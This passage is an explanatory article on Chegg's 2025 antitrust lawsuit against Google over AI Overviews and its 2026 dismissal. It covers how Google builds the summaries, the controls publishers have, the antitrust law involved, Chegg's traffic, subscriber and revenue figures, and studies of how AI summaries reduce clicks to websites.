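# Chegg's antitrust lawsuit against Google over AI Overviews and its dismissal

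## Google Search, AI Overviews and the antitrust law behind the suit

*Chegg v. Google* was an antitrust lawsuit over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that answer a query above Google's ordinary search results. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, filed it in February 2025 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. It alleged that Google used its search monopoly to obtain websites' text for the summaries, and that people who read a summary no longer needed to visit the website. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, filed a similar suit in September 2025. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both on 30 September 2026, before any trial. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to Reuters, as quoted in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Are AI Overviews killing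 websites?* (Rao, 2026) gives one reason for the dismissal, which is that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google.

In August 2024 the same judge found that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and Chegg cited that finding in its complaint. But the finding concerned Google's payments to phone makers and browser companies, while Chegg objected to how Google treated websites, and much of the case was about that difference.

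### Chegg's business

Chegg began by renting out textbooks, but subscriptions later became its main source of income. Students pay a monthly fee for worked solutions to problems from their courses, and Chegg adds their questions and the answers to an archive. When the suit began, EMARKETER's *Chegg vs. Google* reported that Chegg put the archive at 135 million questions.

Chegg's archive is so large that hardly anyone would browse it. A student who is stuck types the problem into Google, finds a Chegg page with the same problem, and learns that the full solution is for subscribers. Chegg therefore relies on search referral traffic, meaning visits from people who click a search result, to bring customers to much of the archive. If Google's results page answers the problem, the student may never see Chegg's subscription offer. Chegg blamed AI Overviews for a fall in visits from non-subscribers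 and for the resulting loss of revenue.

To get those visits, Chegg had to let Google read its pages. In Chegg's account, reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Chegg sues Google, claims AI search is harming digital publishers*, publishers let Google copy their content and Google sends them readers in return. Neither side pays the other. A publisher takes part by leaving its site open to Google's software and can withdraw by closing it.

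### How Google uses a web page

A Google program called Googlebot crawls the web, following links and copying the pages it finds. Google stores the copies in an index, a very large database searchable by word and subject. When someone enters a query, Google retrieves the pages in the index that seem relevant, ranks them by how well they answer the query, and returns links to the best ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in the government's own case against Google, describes these steps with references to Mehta's findings. The ranking also draws on records of which results earlier users clicked, how long they stayed on the results page and whether they came back to it.

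Google normally shows a snippet under each title in its search results, a line or two of the page's text that helps the reader decide whether to click. A featured snippet is a larger excerpt that appears to answer the query. Google takes it from one page and shows it in a box at the top of the results, with a link to the source. The text is still the publisher's, but a reader with a simple question may not need to visit the page.

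Google's guide for site owners describes AI Overviews as using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI model writes its answer from documents fetched at the time of the query. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant, recent pages from the search index. Its systems then review the information in those pages, and the model writes a response with links to pages that support it. The model may also send out several related queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. For a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns" and a query about removing weeds without chemicals. A page can therefore contribute to an overview because it ranks well for a query the user never typed.

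An AI Overview is new prose that draws on several sources, whereas a featured snippet quotes one, so it is harder for a publisher to establish what Google took. Chegg's complaint included a screenshot of an AI Overview that, according to Engadget's *Educational tech company Chegg sues Google over AI Overviews*, used details from a Chegg page without attribution, while the page appeared lower in the results. A single screenshot cannot show how often this happened, but it illustrates the complaint well, because users could read the information before reaching the link that might have earned Chegg a visit.

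Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that one would add something to the ordinary results, according to its *AI features and your website*. Even so, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026.

Fetching a page to write an answer, known as retrieval, is also different from training on it. Training adjusts the model in advance using large amounts of text, while retrieval happens when the user asks a question. Chegg's complaint about lost visits is mostly about retrieval, since the finished summary competes with the link. Google gives publishers separate controls for training and retrieval.

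### What a publisher could refuse

When Chegg sued, publishers already had several ways to limit how Google used their pages. Google had documented these controls in May 2024, soon after it launched AI Overviews in the United States, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Releases Official Documentation on AI Overviews in Search Central* (2024). Every control that applied to AI Overviews also applied to ordinary search.

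| Control in February 2025 | What it does | Effect on AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers | Stops Google from fetching the page | Google cannot read the text | The page drops out, or survives as a bare link |
| noindex | Keeps the page out of search results | Removes the page | The page disappears from search |
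| nosnippet | Forbids any preview of the text | Keeps the text out | The listing loses its snippet, and the page cannot supply a featured snippet |
| max-snippet | Caps the length of the preview | Limits how much text Google can use | A shorter snippet |
| data-nosnippet | Marks passages that Google may not preview | Keeps those passages out | The same passages cannot appear in the snippet |
| Google-Extended | Limits training and retrieval for some of Google's other AI systems | None | None |

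The search consultancy GSQi calls removing a page from search entirely a "very big hammer". The preview controls are milder, but a site that uses them to leave the AI answers also loses its snippet in the ordinary results, according to *Google details how to control content in AI search*, a summary of Google's documentation by the marketing-software vendor PinMeTo. Google-Extended did not remove the snippet, but it did not keep a site out of AI Overviews either, because Google treats them as part of Search and uses the same crawler for the links and the summaries.

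Chegg argued in its complaint, which the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) excerpted, that publishers had no separate way to refuse AI Overviews and featured snippets. It added that publishers would hesitate to use such an option even if they had one, because Google displays these features in a way that pushes the ordinary links into the background.

Chegg was right in substance on the first point, since no control in February 2025 removed a page from AI Overviews and left everything else unchanged. Its stronger suggestion, that a publisher who refused would in effect vanish from Google, overstates what the controls did. A page with nosnippet stayed in the index and could still rank, but its listing had nothing under the title. Whether nosnippet gave publishers a real choice depends on how many clicks such a listing loses. GSQi noted in 2025 that site owners were unsure how, or even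 whether, the preview controls would affect AI features.

Google later added the control that Chegg said was missing. In June 2026 it began testing a switch in Search Console, its free dashboard for site owners, with some websites in the United Kingdom. When it announced the test, Google also mentioned talks with the British competition regulator. By 31 August 2026 it had extended the switch to all websites worldwide, according to a Google note quoted in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). That was eighteen months after Chegg sued and one month before Mehta dismissed the case.

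According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, a site that opts out no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode (Google's conversational form of search), and Google no longer uses its text to write the answers there. Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Sites are still included by default. The control does not affect model training, for which Google now refers publishers to Google-Extended, and Google does not list featured snippets among the features the control covers.

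The switch addresses Chegg's first point from 2026 onwards but leaves most of the second unaddressed. According to the help page, content from other sites will still appear in the AI features and may resemble the content of the site that opted out. A homework site that opts out may therefore still appear below an overview based on another site's solution. Publishers also cannot easily measure the effect of opting out, because the reports Google released with the switch count how often a site's pages appear in AI features but contain no data on clicks or queries, as Schwartz pointed out.

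### The antitrust law

Chegg brought its federal claims under the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American antitrust statute. Section 1 prohibits agreements between two or more separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A party that gives in to a demand under pressure can still count as having agreed, but there must be both a demand and an acceptance. Section 2 applies to a single firm's conduct and requires no agreement. A plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and acquired or kept it by improper means. Growth from a better product, business skill or historical accident is lawful, however large the firm becomes. A private company that wins under either section can recover three times its losses.

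The relevant market is the set of competing products within which a court measures a firm's power. To define it, courts ask what customers would accept as a substitute and look at practical signs, such as whether a product has distinctive uses and whether the industry regards it as separate. In the government's case, Google argued against a market limited to general search engines. Mehta found that a specialised site such as Expedia, which answers questions about travel, does not replace a search engine that takes questions on any subject and directs people elsewhere on the web, and he treated the two as complements. He defined the market as general search services. This mattered to Chegg because Google's power over websites comes from the number of readers that only Google can send.

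Monopoly maintenance is a Section 2 violation in which a firm that already dominates a market keeps its position by shutting out competition. The plaintiff must show that the firm's conduct helps keep rivals weak, not just that the firm treated someone harshly.

The lawsuits also use the terms "tying" and "reciprocal dealing" for conditions that a powerful firm may attach to a deal. Tying requires the customer to take a second product to get the first, as when the only flour mill in a valley sells flour only to bakers who also buy its yeast. Reciprocal dealing requires the customer to give the seller something in return, as when the mill sells flour only to bakers who supply bread to its café. In Chegg's account, the flour is search referral traffic and the bread is Chegg's text, which Google serves to the same students Chegg hoped to attract.

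Reciprocal dealing is an old antitrust theory. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made Consolidated Foods, a big buyer of processed food, sell a maker of dried onion and garlic, reasoning that food processors who wanted to keep selling to Consolidated had a reason to buy their seasoning from it. John Mark Newman, an antitrust professor at the University of Memphis, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that enforcers in that decade used the theory against conglomerates and that Penske was applying it to a modern monopoly. He thought it had a chance of succeeding where other approaches had failed.

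Chegg's claim never fit the law exactly, because Google and Chegg had no orders or invoices in which a court could look for the condition, as a buyer and a supplier of onions would. Google's crawler read Chegg's open website, and Chegg had to infer the condition from the way Google designed its controls.

A plaintiff must also have antitrust standing, which requires an injury of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent and a sufficiently direct link between that injury and the violation. In the leading case, from 1977, local bowling alley operators sued the manufacturer Brunswick for buying failing alleys and keeping them open. The operators lost the customers they would have gained if those alleys had closed. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover damages because their loss came from increased competition. Google could make a similar argument against any publisher. If users prefer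 a page that answers their question at once, websites may lose a great deal without suffering an antitrust injury. A publisher must show that its loss resulted from the suppression of competition.

Chegg added a state-law claim of unjust enrichment, which applies when a defendant unfairly keeps a benefit gained at the plaintiff's expense.

Mehta considered Chegg's claims on Google's motion to dismiss, a request to end a case because the facts alleged, even if true, would not break the law. At that stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence such as traffic statistics. He need not accept legal conclusions presented as facts, such as a bare assertion that an agreement exists. The Supreme Court set this standard in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, an antitrust case in which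 telephone customers had alleged a conspiracy without enough facts to suggest one. A dismissal under this standard therefore does not decide whether AI Overviews took Chegg's readers.

### The government's case against Google

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in 2020, and a larger group of states led by Colorado filed a parallel suit. After a ten-week trial, Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had violated Section 2 by maintaining monopolies in general search services and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google's share of general search was 89 per cent, and nearly 95 per cent on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6 per cent of American queries.

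The unlawful conduct was a network of contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for this placement in 2021, and it paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022. Android phone makers could license Google's app store only if they put Google's search bar on the home screen and installed its Chrome browser. Users can change a default, but Mehta found that they rarely do. The contracts covered the access points for roughly half of all American queries.

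He also found that these effects reinforced themselves. A search engine improves by learning from its users, so a rival without queries could not improve enough to attract them. Google trained one of its ranking signals on thirteen months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60 per cent of queries itself, but closed within four years because it could not get efficient distribution. These details come from a brief in which the U.S. Department of Justice argues its own side of the case, though the brief cites the page of Mehta's opinion for nearly every one.

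The ruling gave Chegg half of a Section 2 case, because a court had already defined the market and found that Google had monopoly power in it. Chegg had to supply the other half, improper conduct, itself. Mehta had examined how Google reaches its users, and he described rival search engines and advertisers as the parties harmed. In finding Google liable, he did not decide whether it may require text from websites in return for search traffic, or whether a summary built from that text harms competition.

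In September 2025 Mehta imposed six-year remedies that bar Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini AI and require it to share some search data with qualified competitors (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). He declined to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals are not exclusive.

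Both sides have appealed to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Google in January 2026 and the Justice Department and the states in February. Google wants the whole finding reversed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government defends the finding and also wants a ban on payments for default placement. It says Mehta rejected the ban without first asking whether competition could recover while the payments continued. The two sides jointly asked the court to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on 21 October.

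The appeal matters to publishers mainly because Google argues that Mehta was wrong to define a market for general search services at all. If the D.C. Circuit agrees, a website that sues over AI Overviews will have to prove Google's monopoly power without relying on Mehta's finding. If the court upholds Mehta, the website can cite that finding but must still show that Google abused its power in a way that harmed competition.

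## How Chegg tied its lost traffic and revenue to AI Overviews

To recover damages from Google, Chegg had to show that AI Overviews had cost it money. It argued that when Google answers a student's question on the results page, the student does not click through to Chegg. As a result, Chegg said, fewer potential subscribers reach the site, fewer subscribe, revenue falls, and it has less to spend on new solutions. Chegg supplied figures for visits, subscribers and revenue, but little on how often AI Overviews kept students from clicking through or how much less it had to spend on new solutions.

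### From the answer to the lost click

Chegg argued in its complaint, quoted by Morris (2025) in *Online education company Chegg sues Google*, that AI Overviews lower a website's click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click it. It said this happens because an overview often answers the question and Google displays it in a favourable place on the page. Chegg added that Google sometimes leaves out the link to the source. It believed Google was trying to become "a destination, rather than a search origination point".

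Chegg's complaint includes a screenshot of an AI Overview above the link to the Chegg page it drew on, which shows how Chegg might lose a click. To measure the loss, Chegg would have needed to compare how often students clicked its link with and without an overview above it. Its announcement of the suit did not include that comparison.

Chegg also alleged that Google trained its models on Chegg's archive, according to NBC Connecticut's *Chegg sues Google for hurting traffic with AI*. If that is true, an overview could draw on what a model learned from Chegg even when Google fetched no Chegg page for the query. Copying bears on whether Google acted wrongly, but Chegg's traffic could have fallen by the same amount without it, because a student who gets a satisfactory answer from an overview based on a rival homework site is just as unlikely to click on Chegg.

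Chegg's case needed the overviews to be good enough to replace a visit to its site, which is in some tension with how it described them. Nathan Schultz, then its chief executive, told investors that students were losing step-by-step teaching and getting "low-quality, unverified AI summaries" instead. One would expect many students to scroll past summaries that poor. They could still replace visits, however, because a free, immediate answer may be enough for someone in a hurry, and a student who cannot solve a problem is badly placed to notice a wrong solution.

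A Google spokesperson responded to the traffic claim in general terms, telling CNBC that Google sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that AI Overviews send traffic to a wider range of sites. Both statements could be true and Chegg could still have lost half its visitors, because spreading clicks over more sites may leave fewer for a site that used to rank near the top.

### Fewer visits from non-subscribers

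On 24 February 2025, the day Chegg filed the suit, Schultz said that non-subscriber traffic was down 49 per cent in January 2025, compared with a decline of 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2024. Chegg published the remarks with its results for the fourth quarter of 2024.

Each number is a rate of decline, not a level of traffic. Schultz did not name the baseline, but Chegg reported its revenue and subscriber changes against the same period a year earlier, and the traffic figures probably use the same baseline. If so, non-subscribers made 51 visits in January 2025 for every 100 in January 2024. Comparing the same months matters for a homework company because its traffic rises and falls with the academic year. The two rates are still not quite comparable, because one covers three months and the other covers one.

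The timing fits Chegg's account. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, halfway through the quarter in which Chegg reported the 8 per cent decline, and Schultz blamed the much steeper fall that followed on Google's expansion of the feature. He also said that the disruption from generative AI platforms had "started to stabilize". Chegg's account depends on a claim like this, because students had been turning to ChatGPT since before AI Overviews existed. If they were still leaving for it in growing numbers, that could have caused the 49 per cent fall instead.

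An outside estimate shows a smaller but still large fall. Tunguz, an investor who wrote about the lawsuit on his blog, used the analytics service Semrush and found that Chegg's visitors from unpaid search results had fallen 34 per cent within months, from 5.6 million to 3.7 million. Semrush's figures are estimates, and they may differ from Chegg's own count of visits by non-subscribers.

Tunguz also found that the number of search terms for which Chegg appeared had fallen from 11.1 million to 3.5 million, which he took as a sign that Google's AI was intercepting students' queries. The simplest version of Chegg's account, that overviews take clicks from the links below them, does not easily explain this drop, because Chegg's links should still appear for about as many searches as before. The 68 per cent fall suggests that Google was also ranking Chegg's pages lower or no longer showing them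 for many queries, which would reduce Chegg's traffic whether or not an overview appeared above the results.

### Fewer subscribers and less revenue

Chegg had 3.6 million subscribers in the fourth quarter of 2024, 21 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Its revenue for the quarter fell 24 per cent, or about $45 million, to $143.5 million. Revenue for all of 2024 fell 14 per cent to $617.6 million.

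The link between subscribers and revenue is the best supported part of Chegg's account, because the numbers can be checked against each other. Subscription revenue fell 23 per cent in the quarter, to $128.5 million. Average revenue per subscriber fell only 3 per cent, so nearly all of the decline came from having fewer subscribers. Chegg blamed the 3 per cent on a temporary dip in the share of subscribers who renewed in November and December, and said renewals had since recovered. Its retention rate rose slightly over the year. This supports Chegg's account, since a company that keeps its existing customers but still shrinks must be having trouble finding new ones, though it does not show why.

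Lost visits also reduced Chegg's advertising revenue, because fewer sessions meant fewer advertisements shown. Chegg reports this income under Skills and Other, where revenue fell 31 per cent to $14.9 million in the quarter. But that category also includes courses in job skills, and Chegg said part of the decline came from customers moving from traditional bootcamps to shorter and cheaper programmes, a shift unrelated to Google's results page. The category's decline was a small part of the $45 million fall in total revenue, of which subscriptions accounted for roughly $38 million.

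Chegg's net loss for 2024 was $837.1 million, more than its revenue, but this is a poor measure of what lost traffic cost the company. Only $6.1 million of the loss fell in the fourth quarter, just before the month in which Chegg reported the 49 per cent drop in traffic. Most of the annual loss came from write-downs, which a company records when it decides that assets such as acquired businesses are worth less than the value in its accounts. Chegg made an adjusted profit of $85.0 million that year, which excludes write-downs, share-based pay, restructuring costs and some other items. A write-down can reflect real harm, since it often means that managers expect lower earnings, but it does not show how much of the expected decline is due to AI Overviews.

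The complaint was less exact about money than the results were. Chegg's lawyers claimed "millions of dollars of harm" and asked for damages and a court order against Google, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Susman Godfrey Lawsuit Alleges Google AI Models Reap Illegal Monopoly Profits* (2025). If the case had gone to trial, Chegg would have had to estimate how many subscribers it would have had without AI Overviews.

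### A hypothetical example of the delay

Chegg's subscribers were down 21 per cent in the fourth quarter, and visits were down 49 per cent in January. The two declines can differ this much because subscriptions respond slowly to a loss of visitors. Chegg still needed a steady supply of visitors to replace the subscribers who left. It counted 6.6 million subscribers over the whole of 2024 and 3.6 million in the fourth quarter, so about 3 million people who paid at some point in the year were not paying in its last three months.

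This example uses invented numbers, not Chegg's. Suppose a homework site gets 1 million visits a month from non-subscribers, and 2 per cent of those visits lead to a subscription, so it gains 20,000 subscribers a month. If the site has 200,000 subscribers and 10 per cent of them cancel each month, it also loses 20,000, and the total stays the same.

Now visits fall by half and stay there, while the two rates do not change. The site gains 10,000 subscribers a month. In the first month it still loses 20,000, so it ends with 190,000. In the second it loses 19,000 and ends with 181,000. The losses shrink as the base shrinks, and after *t* months the number of subscribers is

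100,000 + 100,000 × 0.9^*t*

After twelve months the site has about 128,000 subscribers, 36 per cent fewer than at the start. The number is falling towards 100,000, half the original, where cancellations would again equal new subscriptions. If everyone pays the same monthly fee, revenue for the year is about 23 per cent lower than it would have been. That is a smaller drop than in subscribers because the site still had most of them in the early months.

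These percentages depend heavily on the cancellation rate, as the table shows for the same halving of visits. The conversion rate doesn't affect them as long as it stays fixed.

| Months after visits halve | Subscribers left if 5% cancel monthly | If 10% cancel monthly | If 20% cancel monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 93% | 86% | 76% |
| 6 | 87% | 77% | 63% |
| 12 | 77% | 64% | 53% |

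A subscription site that loses traffic keeps losing subscribers for many months after the traffic stops falling. If Chegg's business worked similarly, most of the subscriber losses implied by its January traffic figure had not yet happened when it sued.

The assumption of a fixed conversion rate is doubtful because the visits that an overview takes away may differ from the ones that remain. A student who wants one quick fact and gets it from the summary was perhaps never going to subscribe. If Google mainly removed visitors like that, a larger share of the rest would subscribe, and Chegg would lose proportionally fewer subscribers than visits. The loss of subscribers would be proportionally larger if Google mainly removed students with a difficult problem and an exact match in Chegg's archive. Chegg reported that its conversion rate had improved over the year, which fits the first possibility,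 but it credited a new marketing campaign.

### Less money for new content

Chegg's last step was to argue that lost revenue leads to less original material on the web. It told the court that it relied on Google referrals for much of the revenue it spent on producing content. Claims Journal (2025) reports Chegg's argument that Google's conduct would therefore remove publishers' financial reason to publish and eventually leave a "hollowed-out information ecosystem". This step connected Chegg's private loss to a public harm, since summaries depend on original material.

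Chegg spent $8.7 million on content in the fourth quarter of 2024, 56 per cent less than a year earlier, but presented the drop to investors as a success. It had begun using AI models to write solutions, and said this had cut the cost of creating content by more than 70 per cent. Students asked 2 per cent more questions that quarter than a year earlier, and Chegg added nearly 26 million solutions to its archive over the whole of 2024.

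The spending figures do not support the last step, at least for 2024. The archive was growing, and Chegg attributed the lower spending to cheaper production. A further fall in revenue might still have forced it to produce less later. The figures also weaken the wider warning somewhat, because the models Chegg used, including Meta's Llama and models from Anthropic and Mistral, had made homework solutions much cheaper to produce for everyone, including competitors.

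### The strategic review

On the day it filed the suit, Chegg announced a strategic review with three possible outcomes: being sold to another company, going private, or staying as it was. It hired the bank Goldman Sachs for the review. Schultz said that the review and the lawsuit were connected and that Chegg "would not need to review strategic alternatives" without AI Overviews. Bloomberg Law's *Chegg Sues Alphabet, Says Google AI Led to Strategic Review* (2025) also reported this remark.

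He reasoned that Chegg still had a good product, a well-known brand and subscribers who stayed, but that Google was keeping new students from reaching it. If so, the company's troubles had an outside cause that a court might remedy. The statement also raised the stakes of the lawsuit, because Chegg now blamed Google for putting its independence in doubt as well as for a bad year.

Chegg's claim is hard to accept in full because its business was declining before AI Overviews. Its shares had topped $113 four years before the lawsuit, during the pandemic, when many students were studying at home. Demand fell as they returned to campus, and the shares lost half their value in 2023 when Chegg said that students were using ChatGPT. By February 2025 Chegg had also laid off more than 700 people in two rounds of cuts. AI Overviews may well have turned a declining business into one that needed a buyer.

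Morris reported that Chegg's shares lost a third of their value after the filing and were trading just above $1, close to the level at which the stock exchange can begin delisting a company. The fall can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone, because Chegg also forecast first-quarter revenue of $114 million to $116 million that afternoon, when analysts had expected $138.1 million. The chief financial officer, David Longo, attributed the weak outlook to "industry challenges" that were reducing traffic and new subscriptions.

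### What happened to the company

Chegg found no buyer and did not go private. In late October 2025 it announced another restructuring, with heavy job losses, and Dan Rosensweig, its chief executive before Schultz, returned to the post. In Chegg's results for the third quarter of 2025, Rosensweig said that the rise of AI and the resulting loss of traffic had disrupted almost every business that sells directly to consumers. He called the cuts hard but necessary. Chegg expected to spend $15 million to $19 million on severance and related costs.

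The company now had two parts. The homework business, renamed academic services, would be run to generate cash. Chegg Skilling, which combined the language-learning service Busuu with courses in workplace skills, would sell mainly to employers and was supposed to grow by more than 10 per cent a year. This reduced Chegg's dependence on search, since employers do not usually find staff training by searching Google for help with homework. Chegg planned to cut its yearly expenses from $536 million in 2024 to below $250 million by 2026.

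Revenue continued to fall, as the table shows. Adjusted EBITDA measures operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and various costs the company excludes. The 2026 figures come from StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Adjusted EBITDA |
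|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $143.5 million | −24% | $36.6 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% | $13.3 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $51.9 million | −51% | $9.1 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% | $5.4 million |

For the fourth quarter of 2026, Chegg forecast revenue of $38 million to $40 million, a little over a quarter of its revenue in the same quarter two years earlier. Subscriber numbers are harder to follow because Chegg included the count in the highlights of its results in February 2025 but had stopped doing so by the third quarter of that year. Revenue from academic services, a rough guide to the trend, halved from $60.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Chegg said that both traffic and subscribers had declined.

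Chegg Skilling did not make up the difference. Its revenue fell 6 per cent to $16.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, although Chegg had expected steady growth. Rosensweig changed direction again and said Chegg would become an "employability company", helping people find internships, learn job skills and get full-time work, as StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026) reported. Chegg launched a platform for this at Internships.com in September 2026, and it had attracted more than 100,000 visitors by early November.

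The cuts kept Chegg solvent. At the end of 2024, its cash and investments exceeded its debt by $42 million. By the end of September 2026, it had repaid its convertible notes, a form of debt that can be exchanged for shares, and still held $43.6 million. But in November 2026 its shares traded at 68 cents, which valued the company at about $74 million.

Chegg later broadened its explanation for the decline. In February 2025, Schultz had said that Chegg would not have needed a strategic review without AI Overviews. In November 2026, a month after Mehta dismissed the suit, Chegg blamed lower traffic and students' growing use of free and paid AI services, which it said was reducing both visits and subscriptions.

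## How well other evidence supports Chegg's account

Outside evidence gives good support to Chegg's claim that AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites, but less to the claim that they caused most of Chegg's decline. The company had already lost business because of the end of the pandemic and competition from ChatGPT, and the studies of clicks cover searches in general or Wikipedia, not homework sites.

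### The decline before AI Overviews

Chegg's trouble began when students returned to campus, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In November 2021 Chegg reported that far fewer students than expected had enrolled that autumn, and that learning sites in the United States and Canada had seen "significantly reduced traffic" since the semester began. It cut its revenue forecast for the year by $47 million, according to the education blog On EdTech. Its shares fell 48.8 per cent in a day to $32.12, according to *Chegg, Inc*, the law firm Glancy Law's page for Chegg shareholders.

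At first Chegg saw no effect from ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023, its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that students' interest in the chatbot had jumped since March. "We now believe it's having an impact on our new customer growth rate," he said. Chegg also stopped giving forecasts beyond the next quarter. The shares fell 48.4 per cent the next day to $9.08, as Publishers Weekly reported. But they had closed at $17.60 before the warning, according to BNN Bloomberg, already more than 80 per cent below their 2021 peak.

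The table follows Chegg's subscriber count through these events. Because demand is seasonal, the change from a year earlier is the better guide.

| Quarter | Subscribers | Change from a year earlier | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 4.4 million | +17% | Students return to campus |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 4.8 million | +9% | Last full quarter before ChatGPT |
| First quarter of 2023 | 5.1 million | −5% | Interest in ChatGPT jumps in March |
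| First quarter of 2024 | 4.7 million | −8% | Last full quarter before AI Overviews |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.6 million | −21% | Google expands AI Overviews |

Some of Chegg's reported growth in 2022 may have come from Busuu, which was on its list of subscription products by 2023 but not in 2021. The homework business could therefore have been weaker that year than the total suggests. ChatGPT also cannot have caused all of the 5 per cent fall in early 2023, because Rosensweig said sign-ups had met expectations until March.

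When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, Chegg was losing subscribers at 8 per cent a year and expected revenue to keep falling. About two weeks earlier, it had forecast second-quarter revenue of $159 million to $161 million, roughly 9 per cent below its forecast for the same quarter of 2023. But it also said in that announcement that the number of new American customers joining Chegg Study, its homework service, had started growing again. If that recovery was real, it ended within months, and the timing is consistent with AI Overviews being the cause.

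If subscribers had kept falling by 8 per cent a year, Chegg would have had about 4.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2024. By this rough estimate, the earlier trend would account for a little under 400,000 of the million or so subscribers it lost over the year. Possible explanations for the other 600,000 or so include AI Overviews and a faster move to chatbots.

### Students moving to ChatGPT

ChatGPT competes directly with Chegg's main product. A business student told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Gizmodo, that ChatGPT was free and instant and that "you don't really have to worry if the problem is there or not". Chegg's archive helps most when it already contains the student's problem, but a chatbot will attempt any problem.

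The investment bank Needham surveyed college students in 2024 and found that 30 per cent planned to use Chegg in the autumn semester, down from 38 per cent in the spring. The share planning to use ChatGPT rose from 43 to 62 per cent. These figures suggest that students were switching, but they don't show that the same students gave up Chegg and took up ChatGPT. Google also launched AI Overviews between the two semesters, and students who no longer came across Chegg in search results might stop planning to use it.

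The *Journal*'s count of Chegg's losses has a similar problem. According to Sherwood News, the *Journal* found that Chegg had lost more than half a million subscribers in the 24 months since ChatGPT's launch, but the last six of those months came after the launch of AI Overviews.

The pattern of Chegg's losses also does not identify the cause. Nathan Schultz argued in 2025 that existing subscribers were staying and that Google was keeping new ones away. Rosensweig had described ChatGPT's effect in almost the same way in 2023, citing slower growth in new customers and "very strong retention rates". Either cause would mainly affect students who had not yet subscribed.

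ChatGPT's effect is easier to isolate on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, because it began well before AI Overviews existed. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites two studies that found people took part less and asked fewer questions there after ChatGPT's launch. Those studies measured contributions, not visits, but they make it plausible that a chatbot alone could badly damage a question-and-answer site.

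Chatbots can also reduce how often people search the web. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who adopted chatbots made fewer web searches. If a student asks ChatGPT first, Chegg loses the visit whatever Google shows on its results page.

### What AI Overviews do to clicks

The best evidence on the summaries comes from a randomised experiment. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Over 95 per cent of these two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have behaved differently because of the test. The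 extension sent the remaining participants to AI Mode, but many of them dropped out, and Agarwal and Sen treat that part as exploratory.

About 42 per cent of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38 per cent. They also raised the share of searches that led to no outside site from 54 to 72 per cent. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is consistent with the overviews having caused the difference. PPC Land reported that the reduction was 39.8 per cent in a revised version of the paper from June 2026.

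Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. The highest ordinary result lost the most clicks, which would hurt a site like Chegg that hopes to rank first when a student searches for a problem in its archive. But Google decides where each overview goes, so searches with an overview at the top may differ from the rest in other ways.

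Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied an earlier period, which includes most of Chegg's decline in 2024. They compared monthly search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Google did not make AI Overviews a default feature in the European Union until early 2025. After the American launch, visits to the English articles fell 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and 4.82 per cent relative to the French.

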